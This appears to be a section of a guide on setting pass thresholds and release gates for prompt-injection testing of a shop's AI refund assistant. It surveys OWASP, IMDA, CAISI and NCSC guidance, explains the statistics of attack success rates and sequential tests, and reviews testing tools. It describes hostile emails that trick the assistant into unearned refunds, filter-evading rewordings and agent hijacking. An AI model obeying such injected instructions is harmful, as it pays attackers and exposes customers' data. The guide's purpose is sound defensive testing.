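An assistant may not be safe enough just because it makes mistakes at the same rate as the shop's staff. Even if both grant 1% of fraudulent refund requests, an attacker could get more refunds from the assistant by sending it thousands of requests overnight. A member of staff would probably notice the tenth strange email from the same person.

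### Enough effort to put attackers off

The shop could also pass if breaking the assistant takes more effort than its likely attackers would put in. The OWASP AI Exchange uses such a rule for attacks that make a model misread its input, for example by misclassifying an image. The tester searches for attacks until they have put in as much effort as the relevant attacker would be able and willing to. The application fails if the tester finds a feasible attack that does unacceptable harm. In the guide's example, the attacker is an experienced machine-learning expert with several days available.

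The shop could have a tester with similar skills to its likely attackers spend three days trying to get an unearned refund. One tester isn't enough, because the time to the first success depends heavily on luck. If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of success, the first success takes 1,000 attempts on average, but it comes within the first 100 about 10% of the time and takes more than 2,000 about 14% of the time. The shop should use several testers and report the full range of their results, including those who found nothing.

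Even a correct estimate of the effort can mislead, because it covers only the first success. If three days of an attacker's time are worth $1,500, the attacker recovers that after 30 refunds of $50, and sending the same email again costs almost nothing. Attackers can also develop their attacks elsewhere. CAISI's new attacks, for example, worked in environments that nobody had adapted them for. Automation lowers the cost further for both attackers and testers.

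The OWASP AI Exchange gives little weight to the effort needed to disguise a prompt injection so that filters miss it. In its view, requiring that effort mainly stops people who are only playing around, because tools that vary an attack are widely available. It tells testers to assume that attackers already know the attacks, and it expects an application to withstand deliberate effort when the possible harm is severe. The effort an attack requires is therefore a reasonable measure when the risk is that bored customers will embarrass the shop, but a poor one when money or customer data is at risk.

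### Limits on what a successful attack can do

Under this rule, the assistant may obey the attacker as long as it can't do serious harm. David C describes the worst case to plan for, in which an attacker can use prompt injection to do anything they could do with direct access to the tools that the model can call. The shop therefore has to list everything the assistant can read, change and send, then show that ordinary code keeps each of these within acceptable limits.

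Testers can check those limits without involving the model. The OWASP AI Exchange advises sending made-up tool calls directly to the code that controls access. A tester could request a refund from the shop's refund tool without a logged return, a refund of $51, and a second refund for the same order. If ordinary code rejects all three, repeating them hundreds of times would reveal little more. The Exchange also warns that controls written only into the model's instructions don't hold against prompt injection.

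David C cites a design principle from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes information from someone, it should have only that person's privileges. When the shop's assistant reads a customer's email, the order lookup would then return only that customer's orders, so no email could extract another customer's address from it. According to the OWASP AI Exchange, an application that searches documents fails if the search returns data the user isn't allowed to see, even if the model doesn't repeat it.

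An insecure assistant can pass because the list of possible harms is incomplete. The refund tool may have a cap, but the assistant can also issue vouchers. A cap of $50 per refund doesn't help much if the attacker can request a thousand refunds. The order lookup may check whose orders it returns but identify the customer by the sender's address, which an attacker can forge. The list also goes out of date when a developer adds a tool.

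Requiring a person to approve each action is a weaker limit than one enforced in code. The OWASP AI Exchange suggests testing whether false urgency, confusion or fatigue gets reviewers to approve what they would normally reject. For example, someone who approves 200 refunds a day may hardly read each request.

### An agreed process, completed

A team can also pass by doing the work it agreed to do. The evidence is a plan written before the test, a record of what the testers attacked and how thoroughly, and a decision and a retest for every finding. The OWASP AI Exchange calls for setting minimum coverage in advance and treats anything left untested as a finding. It also calls for testing single messages and long conversations separately, because resistance to single-message attacks doesn't predict resistance to attacks in long conversations.

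This rule can reveal gaps that a success rate does not show. For example, if the shop's testers sent 3,000 emails but never planted an attack in the help pages that the assistant searches, the coverage record will show that they left the help pages untested.

The team can also easily satisfy the rule without making anything secure. It can work through the whole list using weak attacks and find nothing. It can also find a serious flaw, record that a manager accepted the risk, and still complete the process.

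### Which guidance gives a number

IMDA comes closest to giving a pass mark. Besides the threshold of zero for the worst known cases, it describes Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies. Litmus offers 1,600 prompts and by default requires safe responses to 95% of them, so a chatbot that responds unsafely to 80 can pass. The default reflects the view that most users are harmless and that no application can withstand every creative attack. Agencies can change the default. A single failure in a high-stakes area, such as harmful specialised advice, requires investigation whatever the overall score.

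The shop can't simply adopt the 95% figure, because at a 5% success rate, 5,000 hostile attempts a month would bring 250 unearned refunds. The figure also applies to the measured share of safe responses, which may differ from the true share. To keep the upper confidence bound on unsafe responses below 5%, at most about 65 of the 1,600 responses could be unsafe, even if the prompts were an independent sample of what attackers send.

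IMDA's procedure is more useful to the shop than its number. An organisation sets its threshold before the test, so that the results can't influence the choice, and then reads the failures, because even with a 99% score the remaining 1% can be dangerous. It may tighten or relax the threshold afterwards if it documents the evidence, for instance that other safeguards limit the harm. That is sensible, but relaxing the threshold is also the easiest way to turn a fail into a pass, so somebody other than the developer should approve the change. IMDA also suggests lowering the temperature if results vary a lot between runs, though this doesn't necessarily make the assistant safer.

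Under the OWASP AI Exchange's rule for prompt injection, an application fails if the harm is unacceptable given how likely the attack is. If an attack sets off an alarm and staff can respond in time, the tester may take that into account. Serious outcomes still count even if testers seldom see them. The rule is close to the expected-loss calculation, but it gives no number and leaves the arithmetic to the tester. For AI agents, testers should also give the rate at which each finding recurs.

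In the United States, CAISI's post on agent hijacking recommends examining each malicious task separately and sets no pass mark. A low success rate for stealing a user's files can matter more than a high one for sending a harmless email. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which released a draft on attacks and defences on 9 November 2026. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) defines common terms and classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, among other things. NIST (2026) says the draft focuses on attacks on AI agents and invites comments until 18 December. It wants the shared vocabulary to inform later guides on assessing security. This vocabulary can help the shop state which attacks a test covered.

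In his article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives no acceptable success rate, but he says a system may not be a good use for a language model if its security can't tolerate the risk that remains after all precautions. He also warns buyers about products that claim to stop prompt injection altogether.

### The argument that no security meter exists

*No Security Meter for AI* (2026), from the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, rejects the idea that a score can show whether an AI system is secure. CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, describes Gary McGraw, who co-founded the institute, as an authority on software security.

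The institute considers benchmarks broken even as measures of what AI can do, because publication contaminates them and they tend to measure narrow performance. It cites UC Berkeley research which found that eight prominent benchmarks for AI agents could be exploited for near-perfect scores without completing a single task. Security is even harder to measure because it emerges from a whole system, and a model that does well on security tasks is not necessarily secure.

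The institute also argues from the history of software security, which over 30 years moved from attacking finished programs to analysing their code and design, and then to standards based on process, such as the Building Security In Maturity Model, which describes the security work that companies do. The institute compares AI security today with software security in 1998, when people concentrated on penetration tests and one common type of flaw, the buffer overflow. It concludes that organisations should manage risk through good assurance processes, but that even these will not produce a security meter.

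Schneier (2026), in *On AI Security*, called it a good report but added no argument of his own. A reader named Clive Robinson commented under the post that you have to know what you are measuring before you measure it. He concluded that the output of language models can't be measured or trusted, but his first point can also support more careful measurement.

Before anyone can rely on process, somebody has to find out which processes work. Two shops could complete the same checklist even though one shop's assistant grants unearned refunds three times as often as the other's. Attacking both assistants with the same emails would reveal that difference, which the checklist can't show. The Berkeley result is also a weaker argument against the shop's test than against public benchmarks, because a payment log is much harder to fool than a badly built scoring program. The institute makes a good case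 against a single score for "security", but testers can still measure how often a particular kind of attack gets a refund.

### When a rate has a meaning

Chouldechova and colleagues wrote before the institute's paper appeared, but their work supports the best answer to it. They argue that a success rate can measure something definite once the tester has specified what counts as success, which goals the attacker might pursue and how often, and the conditions, such as the attacker's information and resources. The measured rate then estimates the probability of success under that threat model.

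They compare this with a medical trial, in which participants' survival is evidence about a wider group of patients. A trial that compared three-year survival under an old treatment with two-year survival under a new one would be worthless, however many patients took part. A precise definition isn't enough either. A tester could define unsafe behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus" and measure it perfectly, but would learn nothing about safety.

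The main weakness of this view is that attackers look for whatever the defence misses, whereas patients in a medical trial don't change their illness to defeat the treatment. The shop can define a distribution of hostile emails and measure the success rate on it precisely, but the next attacker can send something outside that distribution, as happened in CAISI's experiment.

Attack success rates are still useful for narrower purposes. In the competition with 13 models, the number of successful attacks differed sharply between models, which can help a shop choose one. A high rate is also stronger evidence of weakness than a low rate is of security, because a low rate may only reflect a weak attacker.

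### Whether limits matter more than rates

The main argument for putting design before measurement is that a design limit, such as a limit on refunds, applies to every attacker, including one more skilled than the tester. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), Perplexity, the Frontier Model Forum, Elastic and CrowdStrike all told NIST that there should be at least one layer of deterministic enforcement outside the model. The consultancy BCG wrote that the security question is shifting from what a model can generate to what a system may execute. Some of these companies sell security products, but David C reaches the same conclusion from how the models work. He compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program with special privileges that somebody without them tricks into acting on their behalf. Developers can repair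 an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models inherently confusable.

But some harm doesn't depend on privileges. An assistant can write a phishing message or mislead a customer about their rights with only the ability to reply. Limiting privileges can also remove what makes an assistant useful. David C advises against giving a model that reads emails from random outsiders any access to privileged tools. Taken strictly, that rules out a refund tool with general powers. The shop can keep a restricted tool for logged returns, because the customer is entitled to that money anyway. A refund for a parcel that arrived damaged is harder, since the warehouse may have no record to check. For those refunds, the shop has to choose between setting a low cap, having staff decide, and trusting a measured success rate.

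The shop can therefore use different rules for different goals. It can require limits in code for returned goods and customers' addresses, and test those limits directly. For damaged parcels, it can cap payments and require the attack success rate to stay below a limit based on the expected loss. Phishing messages involve no payment to cap, so the shop needs a success rate and a judgement about how much harm one message could do. A fixed suite is probably enough to test attempts to extract the assistant's instructions if they contain nothing secret.

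## Using results to release software and confirm fixes

A release gate automatically blocks a new version when a test result breaches a limit. Developers know such gates from ordinary software, where, according to the AI Alliance, they rely on a test failing only if somebody broke something. However, a gate based on an attack success rate can block a version that is as secure as the last one, or let through one that is much less secure.

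### A gate that allows no successes

Suppose the shop's gate makes 300 independent attempts and blocks the new version if any of them succeeds. If each attempt has a success probability of *p*, then

P(block) = 1 − (1 − p)³⁰⁰

The gate blocks 95% of versions with a true rate of 1%, which is probably what the shop wants. It also blocks 26% of versions with a true rate of 0.1%, and these are false alarms if the shop has decided that 0.1% is acceptable. Testing such a version twice gives two different verdicts 38% of the time. If ten releases in a row each have a true rate of 0.1%, there is only a 5% chance that all ten pass.

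A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. *Can We Classify Flaky Tests Using Only Test Code?* (2026) notes that flaky tests make developers trust test results less. The shop can make its gate's results more consistent by running more attempts, as long as it also allows a few successful attacks. A gate that makes 630 attempts and blocks a version at the third success still blocks 95% of versions with a 1% attack success rate, but only 3% of those with a 0.1% rate.

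If the judge wrongly counts 1% of failed attempts as successes, the strict gate with 300 attempts blocks 95% of versions that no attack can break. Each reported success should therefore be checked by a person or against the payment log before it counts.

Setting a separate limit for each goal also makes wrong blocks more likely. With 20 goals, each with its own gate that wrongly blocks 5% of acceptable versions, the gates together block 64% of acceptable versions.

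### What retries do to the gate

It is a mistake to ignore a security test failure because it disappears on the second run. If a hostile email gets the assistant to issue a refund on the first run but not the second, the assistant still paid out once. Rerunning is the usual way to find a flaky test, and many teams ignore any failure that disappears when they do it.

Some tools make selective retries easy. According to Promptfoo's *Command line*, one option reruns only the tests that failed in an earlier evaluation. That is handy for debugging, but suppose the shop's gate retries each successful attack once and blocks only if it succeeds again. Each attack then has to succeed twice, so its chance of blocking the release falls from *p* to *p*². Repeating the whole campaign after a failure does less damage:

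| True success rate | Blocked without retries | Blocked if the whole campaign gets a second chance | Blocked if only successful attacks get a retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 26% | 7% | 0.03% |
| 1% | 95% | 90% | 3% |
| 5% | almost 100% | almost 100% | 53% |
| 10% | almost 100% | almost 100% | 95% |

With selective retries, a true rate of 10% is as likely to pass the gate as a true rate of 1% was without them. A team that wants to retest should judge the new and old attempts together, using a rule it wrote before the test.

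### How many attempts a comparison needs

Instead of a fixed limit, the shop may want to know whether the new version's success rate differs from the old one's. For two true rates *p₁* and *p₂*, each version needs roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent attempts. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided 5% level, which means that the test reports a difference between two equally secure versions 5% of the time. The 0.84 gives a power of 80%, so the test detects a real difference of this size four times out of five.

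| Rates to tell apart | Attempts per version |
|---|---|
| 30% and 10% | about 60 |
| 10% and 5% | about 430 |
| 5% and 2% | about 590 |
| 1% and 0.5% | about 4,700 |

With 40 attempts, as in its first campaign, the shop would reliably notice only a very large change, such as a rise from 10% to 35%.

The shop needs slightly fewer attempts if it sends each saved attack to both versions the same number of times and only wants to know about those attacks, because both versions then face the same mix of easy and hard attacks. To draw conclusions about other attacks, it needs to test a larger number of different attacks.

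Under the rule in the last section, showing that a version is *not* worse takes even more attempts. If both versions have a true rate of 5% and the shop accepts an increase of less than one percentage point, it needs about 7,500 attempts per version for an 80% chance that the new version passes. For most changes, the shop will have to accept a wider margin or test only the goals that could cost it the most.

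### Stopping when the evidence is enough

If an assistant makes a payment in response to each of the first four attack emails, there is little reason to test another 586. But a tester who runs an ordinary statistical test after every attempt and stops at the first significant result will report too many differences, because each check is another chance for a false alarm. Sequential tests are designed for repeated checks.

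Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, adapts the best-known one, Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, to AI agents. To use it, the shop names an acceptable rate, say 2%, and an unacceptable one, say 5%. It then keeps a running score that starts at zero:

- each successful attack adds ln(0.05 / 0.02) = 0.916
- each failed attack adds ln(0.95 / 0.98) = −0.031

The gate blocks the version if the score reaches 2.94 and passes it if the score falls to −2.94. These limits are ±ln(0.95 / 0.05), which keeps the chance of a wrong verdict at about 5% for a version at either of the two rates.

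Four successful attacks in a row are enough to block a version. With no successes, the version passes after 95 attempts, and each success adds about 30 attempts to that number. On average, the test takes about 220 attempts for an assistant with a 2% attack success rate and fewer than 200 for one with a 5% rate. A test with a fixed number of attempts and the same error rates would need nearly 400. The attacks have to come in random order, because a list that starts with its strongest emails could block almost any version.

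Bhardwaj reports that the method cut the number of trials by 78% in three kinds of ordinary agent task, across 7,605 trials on five models. These are the inventor's own measurements, and the paper also gives an expected saving of about 50%, which is closer to the calculation above. The paper claims savings of up to 100% from analysing recorded runs without running the agent again. This is of little use for a release gate, because old recordings can't show how often an attack works against a new version.

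More usefully, AgentAssay adds a third verdict, "inconclusive", to pass and fail. Without it, a team that runs out of money or time partway through a test will be tempted to count the missing evidence as a pass.

Newer methods let the tester stop at any time without first fixing the limits on both sides. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains them as bets against a hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. The bettor's winnings, called an e-value, measure the evidence against the hypothesis. Suppose the hypothesis is that attacks on the shop succeed at most 2% of the time. The bettor starts with $1, which is multiplied by 2.5 after each successful attack and by 0.969 after each failed one. If the true rate is 2%, the average multiplier is 0.02 × 2.5 + 0.98 × 0.969 ≈ 1, so the game is fair.

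Under the rule in *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025), the tester rejects the hypothesis when the e-value reaches 1/α, which is $20 for a 5% error rate. A version with an attack success rate of 2% or below has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, however often the tester checks the results. Low winnings don't show that the assistant is secure. To show that, the tester bets against the opposite hypothesis, that the rate is at least 5%, and needs 97 failed attacks in a row to reach $20.

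### Confirming a fix

The first section showed that when a repair has no effect on an email that gets a refund three times in ten, a single retest is clean 70% of the time, and ten retests in a row are clean about 3% of the time. Ten clean retests are therefore fairly good evidence that a repair lowered the email's success rate, but weak evidence that it lowered the rate enough, because a repair that only halves the rate to 15% still produces ten clean retests 20% of the time.

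What clean retests show also depends on the attack's success rate before the repair. Three successes in ten attempts could come from a true rate as low as 7%, and at that rate ten clean retests happen almost half the time without any repair. The tester should first send the email to the unrepaired version more times, ideally during the same hours as the repaired one. As with any other attack, ruling out a remaining rate above 1% takes about 300 clean retests.

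A clean result for one email may also show only that the developer has blocked its wording. If the developer adds a filter for the phrase "warehouse manager", the saved email will fail every time, but the same claim from a "returns supervisor" may still get a refund. The tester therefore needs different rewordings that the developer hasn't seen, because repeating one doesn't show whether the others would work. If the tester sends thirty different rewordings once each and they all fail, the result suggests that fewer than about 10% of such rewordings would work.

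In July 2026, the software firm Karakun described Tiberius, an open-source Java library with a function for this. Tiberius saves successful attacks in a file and can rephrase or re-encode them automatically. Developers can check a filter against the saved attacks without calling the model again, which makes the check cheap and repeatable. But this tests only the filter. If the developer rewrote the assistant's instructions, the model has to answer the attacks again. Tiberius also checks that the filter still lets legitimate requests through. The shop needs the same check, because a fix that blocks all refunds would pass every attack test.

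Even a successful fix may let some attacks through. Karakun cites a jailbreak that Amazon researchers found in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic trained a new classifier and said it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. If 1% of attempts still got through, an attacker who could try 100 times would probably succeed at least once. The shop can avoid this remaining risk for unearned refunds with the warehouse check inside the refund tool.

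### Recording a finding that comes and goes

A developer who receives the refund email, tries it once and sees a polite refusal may close the report as impossible to reproduce. To prevent this, the report should state how often the attack works and under what conditions. For the shop, it might look like this:

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Unearned refund of $50, confirmed in the payment log |
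| Original email | 3 successes in 10 attempts (95% interval: 7% to 65%) |
| Rewordings | 4 of 30 succeeded |
| Campaigns | Found in 1 of 5 |
| Conditions | Model version, temperature, filters, date, saved order records |

Companies that pay outsiders to report attacks have to decide how often an attack must work to qualify. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a bounty programme for safety problems in its products. A prompt injection that makes a user's agent do something harmful or leak sensitive data qualifies only if it can be reproduced at least 50% of the time. The programme excludes jailbreaks, though OpenAI runs private campaigns for some of them.

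The 50% rule limits how many reports the staff have to examine, but the announcement doesn't state how many attempts should be used to measure the success rate. If the staff tried each attack ten times and required at least five successes, they would accept an attack with a true success rate of 40% in 37% of cases and reject an attack with a true rate of 60% in 17% of cases. The rule is also a poor measure of harm. An email that hijacks an agent 5% of the time doesn't qualify, but an attacker who sent it to 10,000 people would hijack the agents of about 500 of them.

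garak's *Reporting* takes nearly the opposite view and considers a jailbreak that works on one reply in five a working jailbreak, because an attacker can keep trying. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) used yet another standard. A single prompt had to get the model to answer ten different safety questions, so the programme looked for attacks that work broadly. A prompt that succeeds on each question 90% of the time would get through all ten in one pass only 35% of the time.

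Severity scores handle success rates even less well. Security teams commonly rate conventional flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). OWASP is developing an extension for AI agents, AIVSS, and Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, announced version 0.8 on 19 March. Its formula is

AIVSS = [CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × (F / 10) × T] × M

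*F* is the sum of ten factors, such as autonomy and access to tools, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. *T* depends on whether a working attack exists (0.97 if somebody has demonstrated one), and *M* ranges from 1 for weak protection to 0.67 for strong protection.

One of the ten factors is non-determinism. Suppose the refund flaw has a CVSS score of 5.0, the other nine factors add up to 4, and there is no protection. The flaw then scores 6.9 ("medium") if the assistant is deterministic and 7.4 ("high") if its behaviour varies widely.

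The factor describes how much the agent varies, but not how often the attack works. An email that gets a refund 3% of the time therefore receives the same score as one that gets it 90% of the time, unless the assessor also considers the first attack harder to carry out and lowers its CVSS score. The AIVSS score can even fall when an attack becomes more reliable. The email in the section on varying answers gets a refund 55% of the time at temperature 1 and every time at temperature 0, but making that assistant deterministic lowers its score. OWASP tells assessors to think in probabilities, so a later version could reasonably include the success rate. Until then, the shop should record the rate beside the score.

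### Thresholds in testing tools

Tiberius comes closest to a gate with a stated rate. It runs each attack a set number of times and fails the build (the automatic assembly of a new version) if too many succeed. Karakun's example uses 35 runs. If the attack fails in all 35, the 95% upper bound on its success probability is still 8%. One success in 35 gives a measured rate of 3% and an upper bound of 13%. If a contract requires a rate below 5%, that build would pass on the measured rate but fail on the bound, so the shop has to decide which one its gate uses.

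By default, Promptfoo reports a failure to the build system if any test fails, but a team can set a lower minimum pass rate. Promptfoo's *CI/CD Integration for LLM Evaluation and Security* gives a sample script with a minimum of 95%. Over 300 attempts, that minimum allows up to 15 successful attacks, and an assistant with a true attack success rate of 5% would pass 57% of the time.

garak has a setting called "eval_threshold", with a default of 0.5, that a hurried developer could mistake for such a limit. As garak documents it, the setting decides when a single response counts as a successful attack. Lowering it makes the judge stricter and has no direct effect on how many successes a release may have.

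Three other features of garak matter for a gate:

- Its documentation now gives a default of five responses per prompt, where the page for version 0.15.0 gave ten. An attack that works 10% of the time succeeds at least once in ten responses 65% of the time, but in five only 41% of the time. A scanner update can therefore make an unchanged assistant look safer.
- It computes confidence intervals by resampling the results, once there are at least 30. If all 30 attacks failed, plain resampling can only produce more failures and gives an interval from 0% to 0%, although the true upper bound is about 10%.
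- Its relative scores compare a target with a reference set of other models. garak notes that frequent updates to this set make runs hard to compare, so a release gate should use absolute success rates.

A release gate needs a separate rule for attacks that end in errors. In Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building AI agents, an attack that crashes gets no verdict and doesn't count towards the success rate. But the toolkit's *Scoring attacks* warns that the field called "passed" is always true for such an attack. A gate that checks only this field would pass a version even if every attack had crashed. One of Promptfoo's sample checks has a similar gap, because it counts failures but ignores the separate count of errors. The shop's gate should require a minimum number of valid attempts and treat a run with fewer as inconclusive.

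### Cost and timing of retests

Bhardwaj estimates that one check of 50 scenarios with 100 trials each would cost $25,000 to $75,000 if each run of a complex agent costs $5 to $15. His own experiments cost $227 for 7,605 trials, or about 3 cents each. At that price, the shop's gate of 300 attempts would cost $9, and comparing two versions with 590 attempts each would cost $35. Showing that a version is at most one point worse would cost $450. Because the cost per run varies so much, the shop should measure the cost of its own attempts before choosing a design.

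Reusing saved responses can reduce the cost of testing but may also invalidate a test. Promptfoo recommends caching to speed up builds, and its example keeps responses for 24 hours. An attempt that reads a stored response provides no new evidence, and it can't show whether the provider has replaced the model since the response was saved. Promptfoo has an option to turn off caching, and security tests should use it.

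The shop should retest whenever it changes the assistant's instructions, tools, data sources or filters. One of Promptfoo's examples starts a test only when the prompt files or the test's own configuration change, so changing the order lookup would not trigger a test. For small changes, a short run of saved attacks may be enough. NVIDIA's *Configuration Schema* similarly recommends garak's fast probes during development and has a setting that adds the slower, more thorough ones. If only the judge changes, the shop can rescore saved responses without attacking the assistant again.

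A provider's model update calls for a full comparison, even if the shop's own code hasn't changed. Help Net Security's *ASAPP expands adversarial testing for enterprise AI systems* describes a company that uses Promptfoo to track the attack success rate for each model update. If the provider offers dated versions, the shop can test the new one before switching.

The shop needs a small regular test to catch updates that arrive without notice. It could send 50 saved attacks a day, drawn at random, and restart the $1 bet against a 2% success rate every Monday. At 3 cents per attempt, this costs about $10 a week, and it would raise a false alarm in at most one week in twenty. If a weekend update raised the success rate to 10%, the bet would reach $20 after about a day on average. If the update raised the rate to 5%, the bet would take about four days to reach $20.
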